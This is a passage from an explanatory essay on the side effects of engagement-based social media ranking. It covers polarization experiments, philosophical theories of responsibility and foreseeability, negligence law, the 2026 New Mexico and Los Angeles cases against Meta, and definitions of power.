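| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones in which liberals or conservatives took unexpected positions | Fell, but not significantly |
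| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both Republicans and Democrats to value | Fell, but not significantly |
| Add News | Inserted news on topics that interested the person, from 95 credible outlets across the political spectrum | −0.044 |

Across all five, affective polarization fell by 0.027 standard deviations. If the scores follow a bell curve, this would move a person from the middle of the population to about the 49th percentile. On the thermometer, the gap between people's feelings towards the two parties narrowed by 1.5 degrees, equal in size to about two and a half years of the national trend. Part of this came from people cooling towards their own party, so they warmed towards the other party by less than 1.5 degrees. Piccardi and colleagues measured only feelings towards the other party, so the difference between their 2.11-degree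 effect and this one is larger than the two figures suggest.

The rankers reduced time on Facebook by 22 seconds a day and on Reddit by 12, but increased time on X by 19. The exception was Diverse Approval, which reduced time on X and had no significant effect on the other two platforms. Stray and colleagues conclude that we can't assume every platform has reached the point where any improvement for society must hurt business. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem describes an optimizer that has pushed its metric as high as it can go. If X was trying to raise time on the site, its ranking hadn't reached that maximum.

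People liked the altered feeds slightly less. An index of their experiences, which covered meaningful connections, useful learning, upsetting events and content they considered bad for the world, fell by 0.038 standard deviations. Most of this fall came from Challenging Stereotypes and Add News. Add News lowered the index the most, and it also reduced polarization the most. Stray and colleagues don't know why these two rankers made people's experiences worse, but suggest that news can be depressing, that people dislike having their preconceptions contradicted, and that the rankers may have removed posts people valued.

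Most other outcomes did not change. The researchers found no effect on well-being, empathy with the other party, support for political violence, or beliefs about how much the other party supported it. People also did not know more about the news, even with Add News, which the team had included for that purpose. General trust in other people rose by 1.7 points out of 100.

There are reasons to be cautious about the fall in polarization. The team had registered ten main outcomes in advance. If the rankers had no effect on any of them and the tests were independent, there would be a 40 percent chance that at least one result would pass the usual 5 percent threshold. The fall in polarization passed that threshold but not the stricter 1 percent one, unlike the changes in people's experience and in time on X. Only 3,739 people answered the final survey, although those who dropped out didn't differ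 noticeably between groups. The researchers also departed from parts of their plan, for instance by merging two measures of experience into one and replacing a measure of engagement after a software fault spoiled its data. However, all five estimates were in the same direction, and the result agrees with Piccardi's.

### Effects that pass through other people

These experiments, like Facebook's tests of its 2018 ranking, changed too few feeds to give publishers a reason to write differently. Milli and colleagues note the related problem that their comparison may understate the ranking's total effect if Twitter's users had already learned to write angrier tweets.

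Users also influence one another. Suppose a person sees 20 hostile posts a day, 10 original and 10 reshared by friends, and that friends reshare in proportion to the number of hostile posts they see. If she alone used a program that hides half of all hostile posts, her exposure would fall from 20 to 10. If the platform gave the program to everyone, her friends would also see fewer hostile posts and reshare fewer. Her exposure would settle at about 6.7 posts a day, because friends would reshare 3.3 and the program would hide half of the resulting 13.3. An experiment on individuals would therefore understate the benefit, since it would measure only the drop to 10.

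Stray and colleagues expect larger effects on a whole platform for this reason, and because journalists and politicians might write more constructively if that brought them readers. They also couldn't alter feeds on phones, where people do most of their scrolling. But the effect could be smaller. Suppose people who write hostile posts learned to disguise them, so that the program caught only a quarter of them. In the same example, exposure would settle at 12 posts a day, more than the experiment would lead us to expect.

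Such disguises might be easy to find, because the programs that recognize good and bad posts make mistakes. Stray and colleagues planned to reward nuance, but dropped that measure when they found that it mostly detected long comments. A platform that used it would have taught people to write longer comments. They also dropped measures of profanity and sexually explicit language because these flagged too many constructive posts. A publisher whose income depends on the ranking has much more reason to exploit such errors than anyone in a six-month experiment.

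Researchers have to randomize whole communities to detect effects that pass between people. D'Ignazi and colleagues did this on a small scale by building a news site where each reader's clicks changed the ranking that later readers saw. In one version, a click added 1 point to an article's popularity, and highlighting the article could add another 100. Readers with extreme views highlighted more often, so the articles they liked rose in the ranking, and readers with more moderate views then clicked on them too. An experiment that varied the ranking for one reader at a time would have missed this effect because it would have held other readers' influence constant. The study measured what people read but not whether their beliefs changed, and it would be much harder to divide a real platform's users into groups that don't influence one another.

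### How much control measurement gives

The evidence now favours reducing hostility by demoting hostile posts or adding good news sources, though before these experiments people might reasonably have chosen a chronological feed. Measurement has therefore given people some control over affective polarization, but the effects are a degree or two on a 100-degree thermometer. Stray and colleagues cite a review in which other attempts to reduce hostility, mostly one-off encounters, shifted the thermometer by 5.4 degrees on average. The effects of those encounters may fade, and they are hard to repeat for millions of people, whereas a platform can keep a new ranking running for everyone.

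A company would also find it hard to steer by an effect this small. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a change of 0.027 standard deviations with a single survey, it would need about 21,500 answers from each of two groups. It would need fewer if it also surveyed people beforehand, as Stray's team did. In the invented A/B test, the rise in comments from 0.50 to 0.52 was even smaller, at 0.01 standard deviations, but the company detected it easily because its software counted the comments of two million people. A platform that runs 10,000 experiments a year would need 430 million survey answers to check each of them for polarization this way. In practice it could check only its largest changes, or use software to count hostile posts and assume that people's feelings change with the count.

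Such a count would take little time or money, and it would let engineers control hostility by feedback, much as they control comments. It would also become a second target metric, with the usual risk that people learn to improve the count without becoming any less hostile. Occasional surveys could show whether the count still matched how people felt.

The loss in engagement looks modest so far. The largest average loss in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge was those 22 seconds a day on Facebook, and time spent on X increased. But a company that refuses any loss in its target metric would have to reject most of these rankers on Facebook. Facebook apparently refused any such loss when it limited its 2020 fix to civic and health posts.

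Nobody yet has a good way to measure some other side effects, such as how a ranking affects the quality of journalism or the positions that parties adopt. Researchers studying hostility knew what to look for because critics had complained about angry feeds for years. They could also measure it with the feeling thermometer, a survey scale with decades of past readings. For a side effect that no one has complained about yet, researchers have neither that guidance nor an established measure.

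## Responsibility, legal liability and power without foresight

Suppose the engineer who raised the comment weight did not control the rise in insults, because nobody had told her about it and the company didn't count insults. The people insulted may still blame her, sue her employer, or complain that one company has too much power over how people treat each other. Her lack of control at the time doesn't settle any of these complaints, because people can be responsible for things they could no longer help, and on some definitions they can have power without realizing it.

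### Tracing responsibility to an earlier choice

Dan gets drunk at a party and drives home. His reflexes are so slow that he runs over a pedestrian. He couldn't help it at that moment, but nobody would excuse him, because he could have stayed sober. Philosophers call this kind of explanation *tracing*, since it traces his responsibility back to an earlier choice that he did control. Fischer and Tognazzini (2009) discuss the example in *The Truth about Tracing* and add the condition that, when Dan started drinking, he must have been in a position to know that he might drive home drunk and hurt someone. He easily meets this condition, because everybody knows what alcohol does to drivers.

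On a platform, tracing would lead back from the rise in insults to the decisions that left the engineer unable to see it, such as counting comments without sorting them by kind. But the people who made those decisions may not have expected any harm.

Manuel Vargas raised this problem for tracing in 2005 with the story of Jeff the Jerk. At fifteen, Jeff notices that the boys who get the most attention from girls are rude, so he trains himself to be rude too. It works, and within a year he no longer has to pretend. Decades later, as a middle manager, he has to lay off some long-serving employees, and he does it crudely and insensitively, without thinking about it. Vargas expects us to think that Jeff is responsible for how he treated them. But Vargas also holds that Jeff's character is by now too fixed for him to control this, and that no fifteen-year-old could have foreseen it. If all this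 is true, tracing can't explain why Jeff is responsible. We would have to revise either the idea of tracing or the condition about knowledge, or accept that people are responsible for much less than we thought.

Fischer and Tognazzini doubt that Jeff lacks control, since we usually assume that even thoroughly rude people can restrain themselves. But their main reply grants that he lacks it and concerns how to describe the outcome. Jeff could not have foreseen that he would lay off those employees on that day in that manner, and he probably could not have foreseen that he would lay off anybody. But he could have foreseen that if he became a jerk, he would treat some people badly, and they think that is enough. Someone who decides to get drunk also doesn't know exactly what he will do later.

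Vargas had anticipated this reply and suggested changing the story so that the young Jeff thinks he is becoming "cool" and doesn't see the bad side of it. Fischer and Tognazzini answer that, whatever Jeff called his new habits, they would still lead him to treat people badly, and he should have expected that they might.

If they are right, the engineer didn't need to foresee that insults would rise from 2 to 3 percent of comments to be responsible for it. It might be enough that she could have foreseen more hostility. But a description of the harm can also be too broad. Anyone who launches a thousand changes can foresee that some will do harm, and if that were enough, the engineer would be responsible for every harm her changes caused. A natural limit is to count only harms connected to what made the choice risky. Becoming a jerk is risky because jerks treat people badly, and rewarding comments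 is risky because people often comment when they are angry. That connects the new weight to insults, but not, for example, to a change in how many books people buy.

### Whether the engineer had to foresee the effect

According to Carolina Sartorio's Principle of Derivative Responsibility, which Talbert (2024) quotes in *Blameworthiness and Causal Outcomes*, a person who is responsible for one thing is also responsible for what it causes, provided that she meets the relevant conditions about knowledge. The transfer premise is similar, but it concerns control instead of responsibility and has no condition about knowledge. One can therefore accept Sartorio's principle and deny that engineers are responsible for effects nobody could have expected.

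Philosophers disagree about how much a person has to know to be responsible for an effect of her action. Michael Zimmerman requires *actual foresight*, meaning she must have realized that the action might have the effect. Gideon Rosen requires only *reasonable foreseeability*, meaning she could have realized it. Miller, in *Reasonable Foreseeability and Blameless Ignorance*, argues for actual foresight but agrees with Fischer and Tognazzini that she need only foresee the general kind of effect.

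Both sides agree about two of the cases he discusses. In the first, Dr. Adams gives Jeremy a medicine without knowing that Jeremy is fatally allergic to it. Adams is to blame for the harm because a nurse had offered him Jeremy's records and he chose not to look, although he knew that such records often mention allergies. In the second, which comes from Holly Smith, an executive asks his secretary to survey the office staff's blood types for his daughter's science project, but she reads a spy novel instead. A colleague then has an accident and bleeds to death because the paramedics don't know his blood type. The secretary may be to blame for ignoring the request, but hardly for the death, which nobody could have foreseen.

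The two sides disagree about a case in which Jon throws his little brother's chocolate bar into the next garden to annoy him. The neighbour's dog eats it and dies. Jon knows about the dog, and he knows that chocolate is bad for dogs, but he doesn't put the two together. He could have foreseen the death, so on Rosen's view he is to blame for it. Miller thinks this depends on whether Jon was at fault for not making the connection. His argument has three premises:

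1. A person can be blameless for failing to foresee something that she could have foreseen.
2. If a person acts out of ignorance, she is to blame for the action only if she is to blame for the ignorance.
3. If blameless ignorance excuses an action, it also excuses the action's consequences.

If these claims are true, a person isn't always to blame for the foreseeable effects of her wrongdoing, because she may have missed one despite doing everything she should to find out about them.

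The first premise depends on what "foreseeable" means. Miller uses it to mean what a particular person is able to foresee. If it instead means what a reasonable person in her position would have expected, then the fact that someone took every reasonable step and still missed the effect is good evidence that it was not foreseeable. The two views will conflict less often under that definition, though they may still conflict over a careful person who has an innocent lapse.

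The foreseeability and actual-foresight views seem to disagree about Facebook's 2018 ranking. If a reasonable manager would have expected publishers to adopt outrage as a strategy, the foreseeability view supports blaming the managers who approved the ranking, even though they apparently did not expect it. The actual-foresight view supports blaming them only if there was an earlier fault, like Dr. Adams's refusal to look at the records. Developing the points system in little more than a month could be such a fault, if the people who set the schedule knew that hurried changes often have effects their staff miss.

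Both versions of tracing also have to start from something the person is already to blame for. Such a starting point is easy to find in the cases of Dan, Dr. Adams and Jon, but raising a comment weight is not wrong in itself. If the engineer made every check anyone could reasonably ask of her, tracing gives no grounds for blaming her, even though she caused all the extra insults.

Talbert thinks that outcomes make no difference to blame. Suppose that two companies make the same change with equal indifference to their users, and insults soar on one platform but, by luck, not on the other. Talbert would say that the two companies' managers are equally to blame, because their disregard for other people deserves resentment, and both groups showed the same amount. The harm only makes the disregard easier to notice. He allows that people might be responsible for outcomes in a thinner sense, which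 could include a duty to compensate someone they knowingly harmed. On this view, whether to blame the engineer depends on how much she cared about the people who might receive the insults, not on whether she controlled the insults.

### Machines that learn

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn create a *responsibility gap*. The operator of an ordinary machine, he held, is responsible for what it does in normal use, and the manufacturer is responsible for defects. But a learning machine keeps changing its behaviour while people use it, so its manufacturer and operator can't predict what it will do, even in principle, and they lack the control that responsibility requires. Matthias concluded that society must either stop using these machines, which he thought unrealistic, or accept that nobody is responsible for some of what they do.

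The Chinese platform's sleep reminders come close to the kind of case Matthias had in mind, because no engineer could have predicted which users would stay up later.

Fischer and Tognazzini's answer to Vargas suggests the reply that people who release a learning machine have a kind of foresight, because they know it will do things they can't predict. A man who lets an untrained dog loose in a playground can't tell which child it will bite, but he is responsible if it bites one. Similarly, a company may be responsible for releasing a recommender without limiting what it can do or monitoring the results.

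This reply works only when people can foresee the general kind of harm. Few people would expect a reminder to go to bed to keep anyone awake, so there may have been nobody to blame for the first few late nights. But this gap in responsibility is small, and it isn't peculiar to machines, because unforeseeable accidents also leave nobody to blame. It closes once someone reads the usage records and decides whether to continue.

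Many surprising effects of recommenders don't fit Matthias's description. Facebook had all the information it needed to predict that fewer women would see the job advertisement. The provocative posts after 2018 came from publishers and parties, who can answer for what they write. In a large company, it can also be unclear who is responsible because one employee knows about a danger and another makes the decision. A rule requiring decision-makers to read certain colleagues' memos might fix that, but better software wouldn't.

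### Foreseeability in the law of negligence

Courts have to answer these questions to decide who pays. *Negligence* is the legal term for carelessness that harms someone. A plaintiff usually has to show that the defendant owed her a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and harmed her as a result. Defendants only have to guard against dangers that a reasonable person would have foreseen, and they usually pay only for harm of a foreseeable kind.

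The law holds defendants to the standard of a reasonable person, whatever their own abilities. In *Vaughan v Menlove*, an English case of 1837, a farmer built a haystack near his neighbour's cottages. People warned him that it might catch fire, and he said he would chance it. The haystack caught fire and the cottages burned down. His lawyers argued that he had followed his own best judgment and should not be liable for his limited intelligence. The court held him to the standard of an ordinarily prudent man. Miller's argument would excuse the farmer if he had honestly done all he could to understand the risk.

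Judges have also had to decide how broadly to describe the harm. In 1951 the crew of a ship called the *Wagon Mound* spilled furnace oil in Sydney Harbour. The oil drifted to a wharf where men were welding, caught fire and burned the wharf. The trial judge found that nobody could reasonably have known that this oil would burn on water, and in 1961 the Privy Council held that the defendants did not have to pay for the fire, although they could have foreseen that the oil would make a mess. Two years later, in *Hughes v Lord Advocate*, the House of Lords considered the case of a boy who had knocked a paraffin lamp into an open manhole that workmen had left unattended. The lamp caused an explosion that nobody could have foreseen and that burned him badly. The workmen's employer had to pay, because anyone could have foreseen that a child might burn himself on the lamps. The House of Lords therefore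 described the harm without including how it came about, much as Fischer and Tognazzini do in Jeff's case.

How much care is reasonable depends partly on cost. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand suggested comparing the cost of a precaution with the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. If a ranking change has a 1 percent chance of doing $10 million in harm, the expected loss is $100,000. Under this rule, a company was careless if it skipped a $30,000 test that would have caught the problem, but not if the test would have cost $3 million.

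A platform might also argue that it did not cause the harm because publishers or users freely chose to behave badly. Courts sometimes accept this defence, but they generally reject it when that behaviour was foreseeable. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), a US appeals court considered a Snapchat filter that displayed how fast users were travelling and a reward system that could encourage them to speed. The court allowed parents to sue over what it called the "predictable consequences" of that design.

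### Two verdicts in March 2026

Two American juries found against Meta within a day of each other, but they decided different questions. The New Mexico case, brought by the state's attorney general, was mainly about what Meta told people. The state's Unfair Practices Act covers misleading statements that a business makes knowingly, and it allows civil penalties for wilful violations. According to the New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026), the jurors counted violations by deciding how many people under 18 in New Mexico had used Meta's platforms because they were not properly informed of the risks, or would not have used them if they had been. On 24 March they settled on 75,000 and chose the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, a total of $375 million.

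The verdict therefore implies that Meta knew more than it told the public, but not that Meta controlled the harm, since a company can mislead people about a danger it doesn't know how to reduce.

The Los Angeles case was about design. A young woman said she had become addicted to social media as a child and that this had damaged her mental health. According to Common Dreams' *'Earthquake for Big Tech'* (2026), the jury found on 25 March that Meta and YouTube had harmed her. Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026) reports that the jurors found both companies negligent and awarded her $6 million. A California jury can find negligence without finding that the designer meant any harm. Under the state's standard instruction on negligent design, jurors weigh what the designer knew *or should have known* about the danger against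 the burden of making the design safer. So a company can lose such a case over an effect it did not foresee but should have.

MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026) reports that the judge refused to overturn the verdict on 9 June. Meta appealed in July. According to the Associated Press's *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026), Meta disputes the jury's finding that it designed its platforms to hook young users without concern for their well-being. The companies deny designing their platforms to addict young people and say they have taken steps to make them safe.

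### What Meta's staff knew

After the New Mexico verdict, Judge Bryan Biedscheid held a second trial without a jury to decide whether Meta's platforms were a *public nuisance*, which is an unreasonable interference with a right that everyone shares, such as the right to clean air. Much of the evidence in his order of 6 August concerns effects that some of Meta's staff had already noticed. In 2018 an internal report described features such as autoplay and endless scrolling as "addictive-like". According to an internal document from June 2019, 26 percent of the accounts that Instagram recommended to "groomers", adults who approach children for sex, belonged to teenagers. A presentation in August 2022 reported that 18.3 percent of Instagram's weekly teenage users showed signs of problematic use, and that 7.4 percent used it at hours when most people need to sleep.

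Meta did not aim at these effects, but at least some of its employees foresaw them or knew about them while they were happening. The New Mexico case is therefore more like Facebook's refusal to extend its 2020 fix than like the engineer's ignorance of the insults. The clearest dispute about foresight was over Meta's chatbots, which some users had used for sexual conversations involving minors. Biedscheid wrote that Meta had "expressed exasperated surprise" that people did not use the chatbots as instructed. He was unsympathetic, because Meta had spent much of the trial describing how teenagers get around its safety tools, and he thought anyone could have expected users to misuse the chatbots too.

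Two of the researchers who disagree about how much control engineers have over side effects have also testified. Damon McCoy, who with Edelson and Haugen holds feed designers responsible for what their feeds do, said that people inside Meta had considered autoplay, endless scrolling and low-value notifications to be "dark patterns". Arvind Narayanan, who thinks that engineers have very little control over social effects, told the court that Meta could optimize for other goals, for example by asking users more often what they value or by measuring value over the long run instead of in very short experiments. This is consistent with his earlier view, since engineers may be free to choose a better target without being able to say exactly what will happen when they pursue it.

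### The dispute over the science

To show that Meta had caused harm, New Mexico relied partly on Zachary Ward, an expert in health and decision science, who analysed a 2023 survey of the state's school pupils. Ward estimated that one in ten children aged 11 to 17 had at least one mental health concern that they would not have had without social media. By his estimate, these children made up 21 percent of those with a mental health concern, which implies that nearly half of all the children had one.

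Meta's experts objected that studies do not definitively show that social media harms mental health. A one-time survey can't show by itself whether heavy use makes pupils depressed or depressed pupils spend more time on their phones. Ward adjusted for the other influences that the survey recorded, but the survey could not have recorded all of them. Jean Twenge, a psychologist who also testified, said that most studies that follow teenagers over time link social media use to later depression, and that people who cut down in experiments become less lonely and less depressed.

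Biedscheid found the approach of Meta's experts too restrictive and preferred to consider the evidence as a whole. A civil court usually has to decide only whether a claim is more likely true than false, so his finding doesn't settle the scientific question.

This evidence is also hard to use in the argument about engineers, because Ward estimated the effect of social media in general, not of Meta's ranking or of optimizing for engagement. Meta's platforms also aren't the ones that American teenagers use most. In a 2024 survey by Pew, a research organization, 73 percent used YouTube daily, compared with 50 percent for Instagram. The second premise of the argument, that raising the metric causes the side effect, needs narrower evidence about individual features. Sonia Livingstone, a professor at the London School of Economics, said that it is unclear which features do the most harm, and that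 the evidence for each will be weaker than for all of them together (Huamani and Schuettler, 2026, *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta*).

Meta also pointed to the many other causes of poor mental health in New Mexico. Biedscheid agreed that there were many, but held that Meta only had to be a substantial contributor. He compared the state's teenagers to the "eggshell plaintiff", a person who is unusually easy to hurt. Even in negligence, someone who injures such a person has to pay for the whole injury, including harm of a severity nobody could have foreseen, as long as the kind of harm was foreseeable.

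### A duty to clean up

New Mexico's public nuisance statute requires the defendant to have created the nuisance *knowingly*, while the older common-law version does not. Biedscheid found that Meta had committed both statutory and common-law public nuisance, so he did not have to decide what would happen to a company that knew nothing. But under the common-law version, a court can order someone to stop a harm without proof that they knew about it.

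During the trial, Meta had compared itself to a factory that pollutes the air. It argued that a court may order a factory to stop its emissions, but not to close or make something else. Biedscheid accepted the comparison and used it against the company, treating the platforms as the factory, their content and advertising as its products, and the harm to children as the pollution. Pollution fits the definition of a side effect well, since a factory's owners don't run it in order to pollute.

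He ordered Meta to pay $567 million into a fund, mostly for treatment. The state's expert had proposed a fifteen-year plan, but he allowed five years and reduced the sum further because other companies share the responsibility. He also ordered Meta to limit users under 18 in New Mexico to 90 hours a month on Facebook and Instagram combined, or about three hours a day. For these users, Meta must also hide "like" counts by default and stop most notifications at night and during school hours.

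These orders mostly concern things Meta can set directly. None requires it to reduce depression by a given amount, which it might not know how to do. A few set targets for results, such as a 5 percent improvement in how often Meta detects new images of child sexual abuse, but Meta can measure its own detection rate.

Biedscheid did not order Meta to change its ranking, even though he found that algorithmic recommendations can draw users into harmful "rabbit holes" and that connecting adults with teenagers does the most serious damage. He forbade Meta to recommend teenagers' accounts to adults, but he called the state's requests for changes to the algorithms "vague and aspirational, rather than objective and measurable", and compared them to taking over the factory to clean it. The changes would also probably have violated the First Amendment, which protects free speech, and Section 230, a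 federal law that prevents courts from treating websites as the publishers of what their users post. According to Huamani and Schuettler, Meta said it would appeal, and critics were disappointed that he had left autoplay, endless scrolling and recommendations in place.

### Settlements before further verdicts

Later cases have led to large settlements but resolved little about foresight. In August, a federal trial of the states' claims against Meta began in California. Hutchinson (2026), in *Will Meta be found guilty of driving social media addiction?*, put the possible damages at up to $1 trillion. Meta settled within days, ending the trial before Mark Zuckerberg could testify (Associated Press, *Meta reaches $17B settlement with states in landmark trial*, 2026). Claims Journal values the settlement at up to $18 billion and reports that the agreements cover nearly every state and require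 changes to how Instagram and Facebook work for teenagers.

A second test case in Los Angeles, involving two teenagers, also ended early. TikTok and YouTube had already settled, and Meta did so in late October. Snap, which owns Snapchat, settled on 2 November during jury selection (Reuters, *Snap settles with two teens during trial*, 2026). Companies settle for many reasons, including the cost of a trial, so these agreements don't show that anyone foresaw or controlled the harm.

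In October a New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay a separate penalty of $25 billion after a jury found that it had misled Facebook users about their privacy and its handling of hate speech. Meta said it would appeal. This case, like the state's first, depended on what the company told people. None of these trials tested whether a platform is liable for making publishers more provocative or political parties more negative. A plaintiff making that claim would find it much harder to show who was harmed, how they were harmed, and how much of the harm the ranking caused.

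### Power without intention

A company that is neither to blame for an effect nor liable for it might still have too much power. Whether an unforeseen effect can be a sign of power depends on how power is defined. In *Power* (1938), Bertrand Russell defined it as the production of intended effects. On this definition, a platform that deliberately increases commenting has power over how much people comment, but if it also changes a country's politics unintentionally, that change is not an exercise of power.

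Russell's definition also leaves out effects that people expect but don't aim at. By that standard, Strategic Bomber exercises no power over the children he kills. The sociologist Dennis Wrong avoided this result in *Power: Its Forms, Bases and Uses* (1979) by defining power as the capacity to produce intended and foreseen effects on others, and he counted foreseen effects even when they were not the aim. By his definition, Facebook's managers would not have had power over publishers' style when they introduced the ranking, but would have had it once they read that the ranking rewarded outrage and decided to keep it. Wrong excluded unforeseen effects because people constantly affect one another without noticing, and if all of that were power, the word would cover nearly everything that happens between them.

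In *Power: A Radical View* (1974), Steven Lukes examined power that shapes what people want, so that they never think of objecting, and argued that people can exercise power without being aware of what they are doing. In one of his examples, a drug company that sells a dangerous drug exercises power over the public even if its scientists and managers don't know about the danger, because they could have found out. But Lukes did not think that cigarette companies had exercised power in this way before anyone suspected that smoking was harmful.

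So Lukes does not count every unforeseen effect as an exercise of power. The engineer's company exercises power over its users when it increases the insults they receive, because it could have counted insults but chose to count only comments. An effect that nobody could have discovered would be influence but not power. This limit resembles the test in negligence law of what a defendant should have known. Lukes connected the two ideas, since he thought that we usually look for power to decide who is responsible.

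The two tests can still give different results, because a company could find out many things that no court would expect it to. For example, few judges would call a platform negligent for not surveying enough users to detect a small effect on polarization in every experiment. Yet the platform could have run such surveys for at least its largest changes, so on Lukes's account it may exercise power over its users' political feelings without being negligent.

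It may matter little to the people affected whether anyone meant to change their feelings or politics, but it matters a great deal to a platform's owners, who can't use an effect they don't know about. If Twitter's staff had worked out why their ranking gave right-wing parties more reach, they could have reduced the advantage, increased it, or given it to another party. Research that helps a company control a side effect therefore also gives it power in Russell's sense, which it did not have while the effect was an accident.
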